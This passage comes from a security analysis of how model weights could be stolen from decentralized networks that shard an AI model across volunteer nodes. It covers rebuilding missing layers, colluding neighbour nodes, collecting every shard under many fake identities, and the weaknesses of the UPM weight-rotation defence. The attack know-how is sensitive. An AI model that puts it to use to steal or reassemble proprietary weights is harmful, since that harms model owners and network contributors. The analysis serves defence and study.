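| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% (2 of 32) | 22.4% |

Phi-1.5 showed the same pattern. On Llama2-70B, the other two kinds of training gave nearly the same results as the first.

With the first two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, the copy did about as well as random guessing on multiple-choice tests. It scored 50.5% on a test with two choices per question and 23% on MMLU, which has four. It scored practically zero on maths, coding and trivia, so the 22% ratio doesn't mean that the copy kept a fifth of the model's ability.

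The copy also did no better than guessing when the whole model was hidden, as expected, because the attacker was then training 70 billion random weights on 51,000 examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that hiding the first layers is about as secure as hiding everything. Their results support this only for attacks of this size, where both copies failed completely. In a larger attack, two layers could be far easier to replace than all 80.

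The attack on Llama2-70B had a small training budget of at most 78 million tokens, counting 512 tokens per example and three passes through the data. Huang and colleagues also tried sets of 100,000 to 500,000 examples on Llama2-7B. The largest set raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was missing, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was missing. More data of this kind didn't solve the problem of a missing first layer, although even the largest set had at most 256 million tokens.

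### Which layer is missing

Huang and colleagues also hid single layers at different depths of Llama2-7B. When they hid any of the layers they tested up to layer 14, the copies did little better than guessing. The copy's average score was 37% of the original's with layer 16 hidden, 51% with layer 20 hidden and 86% with layer 30 hidden, compared with 31% when the whole model was hidden. Maths was among the last skills to recover. The original solved 20% of the problems in one maths test, while the copy solved under 1% with layer 24 hidden and 16% with layer 30 hidden.

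The layer at which recovery began varied between models. It was about layer 24 in Mistral-7B, but in Phi-2 only withholding the first pair of layers gave strong protection. OPT-350M, a small older model, had no such point. Its rebuilt copies reached 81% to 91% of the original's average score whichever pair of layers was missing, although the original was not far above guessing on many of the tests.

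The results for the early middle layers probably overstate the difficulty of rebuilding the model. In the models that Su and colleagues tested, most layers outside the first few could be removed without doubling perplexity. An attacker missing layer 10 of Llama2-7B would therefore probably have done better by skipping it than by replacing it with a layer of random numbers, which adds noise to the residual stream.

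Hiding only part of a layer protected the model less. The copy of Llama2-7B reached 85% of the original's average score when one of the first layer's attention matrices was missing, and 56% when all four were. This fits the earlier suggestion that a missing tensor slice is easier to replace than a missing layer. But tensor sharding would leave a slice missing from every layer, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

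### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for hiding early layers. They consider a simplified transformer with L layers, each of which computes

φ(X) = X + AX

Here X has one row per token, and A is the attention table, whose rows each add up to 1. The attacker has every layer exactly right except layer αL, where α is between 0 and 1. The theorem describes the output, rescaled to a fixed size, as L goes to infinity. There is a threshold α* such that:

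- If α is below α*, a randomly trained replacement almost surely makes the output collapse, so that every token ends up with the same vector.
- If α is above α*, there is at least one model whose output doesn't collapse for some input, whatever replacement the attacker uses.

The proof compares two growth rates. The part of the vectors that all tokens share doubles in every layer, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. An error in layer αL can add to the shared part, which then grows by about 2^((1−α)L) in the remaining layers. Over the whole model, the differences grow by at most (1 + β)^L. The shared part therefore swamps them if

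2^(1−α) > 1 + β, or α < log₂(2/(1 + β)) = α*

We can infer little about real models from the theorem. The layers it covers have no feed-forward networks, which hold most of a real model's weights, and no real model is infinitely deep. The second half of the theorem shows only that at least one model avoids the collapse, which doesn't make late layers easy to replace. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much data or computation an attacker needs.

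A more basic problem is that the same growth rates apply to the intact model. Its output would also collapse for any prompt whose token vectors don't average to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a failed copy from the original for ordinary prompts, so the case for hiding early layers rests on the experiments.

### Repairing a lost stage during training

Researchers who train models on unreliable machines also need to replace missing layers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, present CheckFree, a method developed at Gensyn, a company that works on decentralized AI, and the University of Neuchâtel. It deals with the loss of every node that holds a particular pipeline stage. Networks usually guard against this by saving copies of the whole model at intervals, or by making each node store and run the next node's stage as well as its own. CheckFree does neither.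 It fills the lost stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side:

Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁)

Wᵢ stands for all the weights in stage i. Each ω is the squared size of its stage's last gradient, which determines how training changes the stage's weights. A stage with a large gradient still needs more training, so it counts for more in the average, and the new stage takes over some of that stage's work. Training then continues with the new stage's learning rate raised by 10%.

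In an early test on a model with 500 million weights, starting a missing layer from the average of its neighbours worked better than copying one of them, and copying worked much better than starting from random numbers. The attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiments all started from random numbers, which may have made their attacks less successful.

Blagoev and colleagues tested CheckFree on models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion weights, divided into four or six stages. They simulated the failures on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The table shows how many hours the 500-million-weight model needed to reach the same loss. CheckFree+ is an extended version of CheckFree.

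| Chance of a stage failing each hour | Saved copies | Duplicated stages | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 558 | 420 | 368 | 355 |
| 10% | 622 | 420 | 406 | 368 |
| 16% | 634 | 420 | 563 | 461 |

Duplicating stages was faster at the highest failure rate. The 1.5-billion-weight model also trained at that failure rate. After 30,000 steps, its perplexity on web text was 17.6 with CheckFree and 17.1 with CheckFree+, compared with 16.1 without failures.

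The basic method can't restore the first or last stage, because each has only one neighbour and does specialized work. CheckFree+ prepares for their loss by running half of the training data through the model with the first two stages swapped and the last two swapped. Each end stage and its neighbour learn to do each other's job, so a copy of one can replace the other. Neighbouring nodes also keep copies of the embedding and output tables. Swapping slows training when no stage fails. Neither version can restore two consecutive stages that are lost at the same time.

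A thief who held the stages on both sides of a gap could compute a similar average. Without the gradients, the thief could use a plain average, though that worked less well in the tests. But CheckFree's network keeps training on all its data after each repair, and the other stages adapt to the new one. Blagoev and colleagues report how well the whole training run went, so their figures don't show how good a finished model would be right after such a repair, or how much training it would need to recover. Their results do suggest that a thief should start from the neighbouring layers, and that training a model with CheckFree+ would make its first and last stages easier to steal, since the stages next to them would be close substitutes.

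### Two colluding neighbours

Suppose a thief copies all but one of a model's stages from other people's disks. The thief can run a prompt up to the gap but has no record of the missing stage's output. To train a replacement, the thief needs the full model's answers and has to trace each error back through all the later stages.

The operators immediately before and after the missing stage have better information, because one sends the stage its input and the other receives its output. Together they can record what the stage does to every token that passes through it and train a replacement without holding the rest of the model.

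These recordings give a much more detailed target than the answers do. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the missing stage outputs 8,192 numbers per token, while an answer gives only one word or piece of a word. A ten-layer stage has 8.56 billion weights, so about a million tokens would supply as many target numbers as there are weights. Ordinary traffic therefore produces training data quickly, although the attackers would need more than a million tokens in practice because many tokens carry similar information.

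The simplest way to use the recordings requires no training of new layers. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replace a block of layers with a single matrix T. Let M be the output of the last feed-forward network before the gap, Y the residual stream just before the model adds M to it, and H the residual stream after the gap. The aim is to make MT + Y as close as possible to H. The least-squares solution is

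T = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ(H − Y)

The first neighbour has M and Y, and the second has H. When Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a quarter of Llama 2 7B this way, the model kept 90% of its average score on ten benchmarks. Another way of fitting T raised this to 92.5%. These averages include points a model can get by guessing, and some individual scores fell much more than the average. With the least-squares version, the score on a test of Chinese idioms fell from 42% to 19%.

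A matrix of this kind also changes which gaps are easy to repair. Su and colleagues found that removing a continuous block of layers was close to the worst choice when they simply skipped the layers, but close to the best when they replaced the block with one matrix. On a 27-billion-weight model with 64 layers, their method kept 92% of the accuracy on five multiple-choice tests after removing 16 layers, and 82% after removing 24. However, they chose to remove the layers the model could most easily do without, while a thief has to replace whichever layers are missing. The method also can't repair a gap that starts at the first layer.

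Training new layers on the recordings should work better than fitting a matrix. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, did something similar at NVIDIA to make smaller versions of Llama models. They trained cheaper replacements for individual layers to reproduce the originals' outputs, using the loss

MSE(original output, new output) / MSE(original output, 0)

where MSE is the mean squared error. About a billion tokens were enough for the replacements to recover much of the original model's performance. The team then trained the assembled model as a whole, because small errors in one layer can grow in the next.

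Unlike colluding operators, the NVIDIA researchers had the original weights, which they could use to set the replacements' starting values. They could also see the input and output of every layer, while the neighbours of a ten-layer stage see only the input to its first layer and the output of its last. If two stages in a row were missing, there would be even more layers between the recorded input and output.

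Huang and colleagues' third kind of training also used recordings, and it failed completely when the first layers were missing. This may be because their attackers started from random numbers and had only 51,000 examples, but first layers may also be harder to learn. None of these experiments trained a whole missing stage in the middle of a large model from its neighbours' recordings, so it is still unknown what that attack would require.

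Collecting the data looks feasible. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, a billion pairs of input and output vectors would take up 33 terabytes, but the attackers could train on the pairs as they arrive and then delete them. At 100 tokens per second, a billion tokens would pass through in about four months. The attackers could speed this up by sending their own prompts as customers.

### Completing a model, training one, or copying its answers

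Training Llama 3.1 70B took more than 15 trillion tokens. *Puzzle* used fewer than 50 billion in total, about a third of one percent as many, to produce a 51-billion-weight model with 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports a similar project based on Llama 3.1 405B, which used 65 billion tokens to train a modified model to imitate the original and another 88 billion for further training. The result scored 88.1 on MMLU, compared with the original's 88.6, and did better on some other tests. Both teams had the complete original model, so these token counts cover only repairing a model after changing it, whereas a thief would also have to replace weights they had never seen.

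Difficult skills can take more training to recover. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on the original models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B regained about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require writing out a solution. Training it specifically on maths word problems raised its score on them from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original's 79.3%. Another model that had lost half its layers reached only 49% of the original's maths score after about 94 billion tokens of training. A thief might do better, because these models still had fewer layers than the originals, while a thief can add a new layer for each missing one.

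An attacker with no stolen weights can still train another model on answers from the original's public interface. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had full access to its own larger model and trained two existing models to imitate it, for a trillion tokens each. The smaller of the two learned from the larger model's 128 highest-scoring next tokens at every position, whereas an attacker using a public interface may see only the text. A trillion tokens is 20 times the total in *Puzzle*, but the projects had different aims, so copying a model doesn't necessarily take 20 times as much training as rebuilding its missing layers.

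In Huang and colleagues' experiments, when the whole of Llama2-70B was hidden and the attacker had only its answers, the copy reached 23% of the original's average score. When only the last layer was hidden, the copy reached 78%. These results make copying look harder than it is, because a real attacker would start from a good open-weight model instead of random weights.

Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. If two neighbours could replace ten of Llama 3's 80 layers using a billion tokens, they would need about 1/120,000 of the computation used to train the original model. Even with 100 times as many tokens, they would need less than a thousandth. These figures assume that the replacement works, which no experiment has shown for a gap of this kind.

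### What changes at the frontier

None of these studies tried to complete a company's most advanced model. The largest models tested had 70 billion weights in the theft experiments, 27 billion in the tests of linear repair, and 1.5 billion in the tests of CheckFree. *Llama-Nemotron* goes up to 405 billion, but its developers had the whole original model.

Some evidence suggests that larger models may be easier to complete. Blagoev and colleagues think larger models contain more redundancy. Su and colleagues found that critical groups made up 29% of the groups in their smallest model but 15% in their largest. Four models from three families are too few to establish a trend.

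Other features of advanced models could make them harder to complete. Developers add some skills through reinforcement learning after the main training, and these may be easy to damage. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA compressed another of its models, it used up to 100 billion tokens in each of two rounds of recovery training, then applied reinforcement learning to restore software-engineering skills. Mixture-of-experts models also provide fewer recorded examples per expert, because each token passes through only some of the experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each routed expert processes about one token in 64, so a billion recorded tokens would give each one in a missing layer only about 16 million examples.

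If completing a model cost the same share of its training cost as the repairs in *Puzzle*, a third of one percent, an attacker could complete a model that cost $1 billion to train for about $3 million. The true cost could be far higher or lower. The copy might also do well on multiple-choice tests but lack the advanced maths and coding skills that made the original worth stealing.

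## Can one attacker collect every shard under many identities?

An attacker who collects every shard doesn't have to train replacements for missing ones. On a network that anyone can join, one patient attacker with a single machine can collect every shard of a model whose weights don't change. This takes hours if nodes choose their own shards. It takes longer if the network assigns shards at random, but the attacker's chance of success still approaches certainty. The only defences that substantially reduce this risk require the network to know who its operators are.

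### Why an open network can't count its operators

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined peer-to-peer systems that rely on many separate participants. Some of these systems gave the same task to several machines to guard against errors. Others divided a task among machines so that none would see all the data, which is also the aim of sharding for secrecy. Both protections fail if the machines belong to one owner. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

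A remote participant is only a source of messages, and a new identity can be as simple as a new cryptographic key. Without a trusted authority, two identities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant the network accepts can pass as ten participants.
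- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse one machine for each and pass as any number of participants.
- If members can vouch for newcomers, an attacker with enough identities to vouch can admit any number of others.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers needed, the attacker can get 100.

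Douceur concluded that a large open network can't realistically meet the conditions for keeping out fake identities on its own, so it needs some authority to vouch for each participant's identity.

Collecting shards is easier than most Sybil attacks because the attacker doesn't need all the identities at once. One machine can take 20 shards one after another. Many Sybil defences are meant to protect votes. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes an inference network whose nodes rank each other's answers. The network looks for pairs of nodes that rank each other in the top half much more often than chance would predict. This check would not flag an attacker who does the work correctly, ranks honestly and copies the weights.

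### When nodes choose their shards

In Petals, the operator's machine picks which layers to serve. If a network with secret weights worked this way, an attacker could join, ask for the first stage, copy it, leave, and come back for the second. If the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 were split into eight stages of 17 gigabytes, each would take about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and all eight about three hours. The attacker would need more than one identity only if the network tracked which stages each participant had held.

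### When the network assigns shards at random

Random assignment stops the attacker from asking for the missing stages. Long and colleagues worked out how much this helps for a pipeline with S stages and R replicas of each, which makes RS places to fill. In each round, the network fills every place with a node drawn at random from a pool, and the attacker controls a share p of that pool. The calculation has four steps:

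1. The chance that a given place goes to someone else is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all R replicas of one stage go to other people in all T rounds is (1 − p)^(RT).
3. The chance that the attacker holds that stage at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
4. The chance that the attacker holds every stage at least once is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

Suppose the model has 20 stages with ten replicas each, and the attacker has one node in a pool of 1,000. Then p = 0.001, and the attacker's node gets a place in about one round out of five.

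| Rounds | Stages collected, on average | Chance of having all 20 | Chance of having at least 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 17.3 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 19.0 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 19.9 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

An attacker spends most of the time waiting for the last few stages, so one who can train a replacement for one missing stage can stop much earlier.

Long and colleagues give a simpler approximation, (pRT)^S, which replaces 1 − (1 − p)^(RT) with pRT. It works only when pRT is very small, because raising pRT to the power S compounds the error, making the result too high by a factor of roughly e^(SpRT/2). In the example, the approximation is already 2.7 times too high after ten rounds. After 100 rounds, pRT equals 1, so the approximation gives a probability of 1 when the real chance is one in 10,000, and beyond that it gives probabilities above 1. Long and colleagues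 use it to suggest that an attack can succeed once T reaches about 1/(pR), which is 100 rounds here. The exact formula gives 338 rounds for an even chance. The difference between 100 and 338 rounds hardly matters for a model that stays in service for years.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every place in every round as an independent draw. Long and colleagues justify this by assuming the pool is much larger than the number of places. In a small pool the draws affect one another, since a node that fills one place can't fill another, but in this example that changes the result only slightly.

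The assumption that the network reshuffles everyone each round is much less realistic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in which volunteers trained a model with 8.6 billion weights, split into seven stages. A component called the Authorizer assigned each newcomer to a stage when it joined. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture* (IOTA; Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, in which an orchestrator assigns each worker to a layer at registration.

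In networks like these, rounds that leave a node where it is don't help the attacker, so T should count only new assignments. If each one puts the attacker in a random stage, the average number needed to see all S stages is

S × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S)

If stages are assigned at random, an attacker needs about 72 assignments on average to see every stage of a 20-stage model, and about 18 for a seven-stage model. Agora recorded 669 joins in 40 days, so an attacker behind fewer than 3% of them could expect to see every stage of a seven-stage model.

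Agora, though, sends newcomers to stages that are short of nodes instead of assigning them at random. This balances the load, which is good for speed, but it could also let an attacker collect the shards faster. Suppose all seven stages have the same number of nodes and each newcomer goes to the stage with the fewest. An attacker who added seven machines in a row would then have one in each stage, and could get the whole model in one visit.

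### Replicas and turnover

Networks keep replicas because volunteers' machines go offline. If each node is offline a fraction u of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the network can assemble a complete model is

(1 − u^R)^S

If each machine is offline 20% of the time, a 20-stage model with one copy of each stage has every stage online only 1% of the time. Five copies of each stage raise this to 99.4%.

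This has the same form as the attacker's formula, and a higher R helps both. If the pool stays the same, going from 10 replicas to 50 gives the attacker in the example an 87% chance after 100 rounds instead of 500. If the network instead recruits new honest operators for the extra replicas, p falls as R rises, and a single attacker gains nothing. But more strangers then hold each stage, and any of them might leak or sell it.

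Turnover has a similar effect. When a node leaves, the network has to give its shard to someone else, and the departing operator can keep a copy. New workers in IOTA get their layer by copying the weights of existing workers. The network needs these handovers to stay online, but each one creates another copy outside its control.

During training, the weights keep changing, so a stage copied in the first week doesn't work with one copied in the fifth. Long and colleagues point out that inference is the hardest case to defend because the weights stay fixed. A shard copied in January works with one copied in June unless the network deliberately changes the weights in between, as they propose.

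### Stake and registration fees

The network can't detect copying, so stake doesn't deter it. The attacker gets the deposit back on leaving and can use it to pay for the next identity. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) classes stake with phone numbers and IP addresses as costs that carry over from one period to the next. An identity that costs K to create and stays in use for T periods costs only K/T per period, so any one-time price becomes small per period if the attacker keeps the identity long enough.

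Blockchain networks usually set stake requirements to make controlling a majority expensive, but the attacker in the example needs only a thousandth of the pool. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) shows that an attacker can also gain by splitting a deposit among several identities when that deposit secures several services and some are easier to attack than others.

A registration fee that the network keeps is a real cost to an attacker. Bittensor's documentation describes such a fee for each registration on a subnet, a section of the network devoted to one kind of work. The fee rises with each new registration and falls again over time, so it is expensive to register many identities at once but not to register one now and then. According to an older version of the documentation, workers, called miners, don't need any stake.

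The registration fee would have to be very high to protect a valuable model. If an attacker needs 72 assignments and the model is worth $100 million to them, each registration would have to cost about $1.4 million to make the theft unprofitable. Honest operators would pay the same fee. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) puts the price of TAO, Bittensor's currency, at about $345 in March 2026. If registration cost one TAO, 72 registrations would cost about $25,000.

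The machines are cheap too. If a suitable graphics card rents for $2 an hour and the network reassigns every node once a day, running one node for 500 days would cost $24,000. Running ten nodes for 50 days would cost the same and have about the same chance of success, because the formula depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T. The attacker would earn the normal fees for doing the work, which might cover the rent. By comparison, Long and colleagues put the cost of training large models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

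### Identity checks

The remedy that follows from Douceur's argument is to have an authority check each operator's identity. These checks make it much harder for one person to appear as 20, though that person can still recruit friends, set up companies or buy other people's credentials. They also end anonymous registration, which many blockchain networks were built to allow.

Weaker checks also depend on authorities, though less visibly. Douceur noted that a system identifying nodes by IP address relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and that an unrelated change to internet addressing rules could undermine it. Cryptographic keys built into hardware identify a machine, but one person can own many machines.

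Maleki and colleagues propose a check that needs no authority or payment. In each period, every identity must finish a calculation by a shared deadline, and the calculation can't be split among processors. It depends on the identity's key and a random number published at the start of the period, so nobody can do it in advance or reuse the result for another identity. In their tests, one processor core could keep one identity active this way, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message. This would help against an attacker who wants thousands of votes. But an attacker with 72 identities would need at most 72 ordinary cores, at less than a cent of processor time per identity per month, and an attacker who uses one identity at a time would need only one core.

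### Proof of hardware

Some networks check that each node has the graphics card it reports. Chutes, a platform that runs AI models on Bittensor miners' machines, tests a card's memory and has the card do matrix calculations that depend on details of the device.

Hardware checks are meant to catch people seeking payment for machines that don't exist, and networks have good reason to run them. In April 2024, io.net, which rents out other people's graphics cards, had what its chief executive described as a Sybil attack. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes him as saying that about 1.8 million fake graphics cards had tried to connect. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the attackers hoped to collect more of a planned giveaway of the network's tokens.

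An attacker has to run a real machine anyway, because only nodes that can do the work receive shards. The hardware check proves that a GPU exists, but not who owns it or what else that person owns, and rented GPUs also pass.

A trusted execution environment would go further by hiding the shard from the operator. Lee, António and Khan (2024) propose this for the Atoma network in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*. They write that letting anyone join creates a risk that operators will steal proprietary models, and that systems for checking answers don't address that risk.

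### Keeping each participant in one stage

Long and colleagues suggest keeping each node in the stage it first receives, making newcomers wait before they start, and giving priority to those who have waited longest. These rules reduce the number of new assignments an attacker gets. If many nodes are waiting, someone else will probably take the next vacancy. But an attacker who leaves and returns under a new name when few are waiting may get the same place back, because it is the vacant one.

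A stricter rule would permanently limit each participant to a single stage. An attacker collecting 20 stages would then need 72 identities on average, instead of one identity with 72 assignments. This makes almost no difference on a network where new identities are free. The rule is much stronger when combined with reliable identity checks, because at least 20 real people or organisations would have to cooperate. Identity checks alone would still let one verified operator move through all the stages.

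The rule also has to cover validators, the nodes that check other nodes' work. In IOTA, a validator picks a miner at random, copies its weights and repeats its calculations. A validator that does this often enough will copy every layer through its normal work, using only one identity.

### Hiding which stage a node holds

Long and colleagues hide the stage number from nodes. This stops an attacker from waiting for a particular stage or leaving as soon as it receives a duplicate, but the attacker can still copy the shard.

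The attacker could probably put the stages in order quickly afterwards. Duplicates are easy to spot because replicas of a fixed model have identical weights. An attacker who has recorded the activations entering and leaving each stage can look for stages whose outputs resemble another stage's inputs. With 20 stages there are only 380 ordered pairs to compare. The attacker can then check the result by running the assembled model on ordinary text.

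### How concentrated live networks are

Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls between 0.001% and 1% of the nodes. Some real networks are so small that a single node is more than 1% of the total. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports an average of 24.4 active participants at each step of a training run on Bittensor. In a sharded network of that size, one node would be about 4% of the total. Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, but each has room for at most 256 participants, of which 192 are normally miners.

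*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed nearly two years of records from all 64 subnets that existed in February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of it. Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% of wallets receiving a median of 24%. Bittensor changed its economic rules the day after the data end, so the figures may now be different.

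These figures are for wallets, not operators. One person can have many wallets, which would make the real concentration higher, but some large wallets hold stake delegated by other people. Stake also isn't the same as places in the network, but validators' scores, weighted by stake, determine which miners earn the most, and a newcomer to a full subnet replaces the lowest earner. Someone with a majority of the stake could therefore give rivals low scores, replace them with their own nodes, and raise p well above the range that Long and colleagues assume.

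The same records suggest high turnover. Lui and Sun counted 121,567 different wallets, but 64 subnets with 256 places each hold only 16,384 at a time. Either the places changed hands often, or existing operators kept coming back with new wallets, and we can't tell which from the data. By default, Bittensor protects a new miner from removal for about 13.7 hours. In a layer-sharded network with the same rule, even a miner that earned nothing would have time to download a 17-gigabyte stage more than 30 times.

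Chutes tells miners never to register more than once, because their own nodes would compete with one another for work. This gives miners a financial reason to register only once, but it doesn't stop an attacker from registering again to get a second shard.

The company that runs an open network may have all the shards without attacking anyone. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has Agora's full weights, but their overview of the system shows that services hosted by their company, Pluralis, save checkpoints of the run. Those checkpoints would presumably give Pluralis a copy of every stage.

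## Can shards be changed over time so that stolen pieces do not fit together?

Random assignment and registration fees only slow down an attacker collecting the shards of a fixed model. Pluralis Research, a company that trains AI models on contributors' machines, wants the network to keep changing the shards so that pieces copied at different times don't work together. Long and colleagues presented this method, called Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It worked in tests on small models and added little overhead. However, an attacker with two nodes, or with one node and a customer account, could probably still fit the pieces together, and the tests covered neither case.

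### A random matrix and its inverse

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. The network picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, and the two nodes change their weights:

V becomes VT, and U becomes T⁻¹U

The model's output stays the same because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. Both nodes should then delete T. The network repeats this at every boundary between stages, for example every 30 seconds, applying each new matrix to the already transformed weights.

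In an example with 2-by-2 matrices, the first stage multiplies the input (1, 1) by V and sends the result, (3, 4), to the second stage, which multiplies it by U and gets (11, 4). The network then makes two changes, first with T₁, whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), then with T₂, whose rows are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8).

| | First stage's matrix | Second stage's matrix | Sent between them | Result |
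|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 4) | (11, 4) |
| After one change | (0.4, 2.2), (−1.8, 2.6) | (−1, −0.8), (2, 0.6) | (−1.4, 4.8) | (11, 4) |
| After two changes | (−1, 2), (−3, 1) | (−2, −1), (1, 0) | (−4, 3) | (11, 4) |

If a thief copied the first stage at the start and the second stage after two changes, the stolen first stage would produce (3, 4), and the stolen second stage would turn this into (−2, −3) instead of (11, 4).

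To make the two copies fit, the thief needs the product of the matrices used between the two thefts, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Here it is T₁T₂, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The node that holds the second stage takes part in the second change, so the thief can know T₂ but not T₁. If there had been only one change between the thefts, the thief would have known the whole bridge matrix. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they get a stage, which takes a minute at this rate.

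The matrices in the example are orthogonal, which means they turn or flip vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. UPMs also mostly use random orthogonal matrices, because their inverses are easy to compute and rounding errors build up slowly when they are used.

### Skip connections and normalization

In a real transformer, the running total passes each layer on a path called a skip connection. After a change, the layer's adjustment comes out in new coordinates while the total is still in the old ones, so the two no longer add up correctly. UPMs solve this by putting an extra matrix Q on the skip connection:

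output = f(X) + XQ

At each change, Q becomes T₁⁻¹QT₂, where T₁ is the new matrix at the point where X enters and T₂ is the new matrix at the point where the output leaves.

This extra matrix also makes theft harder. Without it, some weights in a stage would depend only on the boundary before the stage, and the rest only on the boundary after it. A thief could then combine the front of the stage from one day with the back from another. Because Q depends on both boundaries, the thief needs a single copy of the stage that fits both neighbours. Long and colleagues call this full incompatibility, as opposed to partial incompatibility.

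Normalization has to be handled separately. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its typical size and then multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. Each weight belongs to a particular position in the vector, but T mixes the positions, so Long and colleagues move the weights into the next weight matrix, where they have the same effect. To measure each vector's original size, the layer keeps another matrix that undoes all the changes so far but leaves the vector turned by a secret random rotation. The rotation doesn't affect the size, and it keeps the matrix from revealing the changes.

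A standard layer needs four extra matrices. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, they would add 268 million numbers to each layer's 856 million weights.

### Ten thousand changes

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two open models, Qwen 2.5 with about 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision, but at 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. The researchers fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applying each change to it, and then loading freshly rounded weights onto the graphics card.

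At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take three and a half days, and a year would require about a million. The researchers estimate that with orthogonal matrices, the error grows only in proportion to the number of changes, so it should still be manageable after a year.

For Llama 3.2, changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the data sent and 10% to the graphics memory in use. Most of the extra time went into generating random matrices, and that work grows roughly with the cube of the vector width. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 has vectors four times as wide, so each matrix would take about 64 times as long to generate. A network serving a model of that size might have to change its shards less often.

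Long and colleagues ran these tests on single machines. They did not try larger models or a real network, and they left out side channels, such as clues from a node's timing or its processor's cache.

### Repairing mismatched shards by training

A thief with a full set of mismatched shards can try to repair the model by training it. To measure how much training this takes, Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a stage and joined layers from different times. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. They then trained it on web text and compared the effort with that of training a new model from scratch.

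Reaching a perplexity of 20, close to that of Meta's original model, took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80%. Mismatched shards therefore helped this attacker far less than matching shards did in the model completion experiments, although they still saved some computation.

A better attack might need much less training. Long and colleagues fine-tuned the stitched model in the ordinary way, but the stolen weights are correct apart from the missing bridge matrices. An attacker could freeze those weights and train only the bridges, each of which has 4.2 million numbers in this model. The researchers also made every boundary inconsistent in their test, whereas a model split into eight stages has only seven boundaries. They mention that with few inconsistent boundaries, the best learning rate was closer to that for fine-tuning than for training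 from scratch, which suggests that such models need less repair. They reported how much training the attack needed only for models with many inconsistent boundaries.

### What Pluralis has claimed

The company's public claims go further than these results. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, wrote that no group of participants could obtain a usable copy of the model without using more computing power than it would take to train it. In the company's own test a year later, one fairly basic method took 60% to 80% of the computing power needed for training. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, wrote that "extraction is not possible". In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues wrote that with UPMs the weights can never be extracted from a node.

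Pluralis has a business reason to want this to be true. It plans to reward contributors with part-ownership of the models they train and a share of what users pay. If anyone could take a copy and run it more cheaply elsewhere, there would be little income to share.

The company's public training runs don't appear to have used UPMs. Avraham and colleagues trained their 8.6-billion-weight model with AdamW, a standard training algorithm that keeps a running average of squared gradients. Long and colleagues explain that UPMs can't convert this average to new coordinates, because squaring removes the signs. They trained versions of GPT-2 with a different algorithm, Muon, and found that orthogonal changes moved the final loss by no more than 0.01. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, which lists runs up to September 2026, doesn't include the UPM paper among the research the system builds on.

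The run with 8.6 billion weights had a simpler protection. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and let contributors join only the middle ones. An outside thief would therefore have lacked the first layers, which are the hardest to replace.

### The chance of collecting every stage in time

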